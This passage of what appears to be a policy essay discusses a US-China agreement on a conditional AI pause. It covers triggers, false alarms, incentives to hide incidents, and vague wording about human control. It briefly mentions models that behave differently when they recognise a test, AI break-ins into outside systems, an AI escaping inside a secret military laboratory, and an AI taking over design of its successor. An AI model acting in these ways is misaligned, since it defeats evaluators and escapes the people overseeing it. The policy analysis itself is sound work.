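When an alarm is raised, the country with more to lose from a pause will probably deny that the trigger was met. The two governments could prepare for this by applying their definition to past incidents before signing anything. If they can't agree on whether the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins would have counted, the definition needs more work. They could also let either side start a short pause, perhaps two weeks, while a joint panel examines the evidence. A government could abuse this by raising a false alarm to slow its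 rival, although it would have to stop its own research too. Having to stop would deter a country in the lead more than one that was behind and had little to lose.

Test results can be unreliable because a company can train a model to pass a known test, and some models already behave differently when they recognise one. A trigger based on a model's real-world behaviour is harder to fake, but it gives warning only after something has gone wrong. Each government could also test the other country's models. Americans can already test the Chinese models whose weights are public, but Chinese testers would need access to closed American models, which Washington would be reluctant to grant.

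Secrecy is a worse problem, partly because the conditional pause discourages reporting through the incident channel. The channel works best if reporting an accident carries no penalty. If a report might trigger a pause, with a loss of 40, a government has a strong reason to keep quiet, and a company has a strong reason not to tell its government. One answer is to exempt a country that promptly reports its own accident from the automatic pause, unless the accident is very severe, and to impose a heavier penalty for hiding one. Breaking into other people's systems is also hard to hide for long, because the victims may notice. But an escape that stays inside a secret military laboratory has no outside victims, and none of these designs deals with it well.

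Vague wording makes all this harder, but negotiators like it because it allows them to agree. If they had insisted on a definition of superintelligence in September, there might have been no dialogue. The danger is that each side assumes its own reading until an emergency. Suppose an AI at a Chinese company takes over the design of its successor, but people there can still switch it off. The Chinese government could truthfully say that the AI is under human control, while an alarmed US government could reply that control means deciding what the AI builds. Diplomats could discuss that example in Miami, when a disagreement would do little harm.
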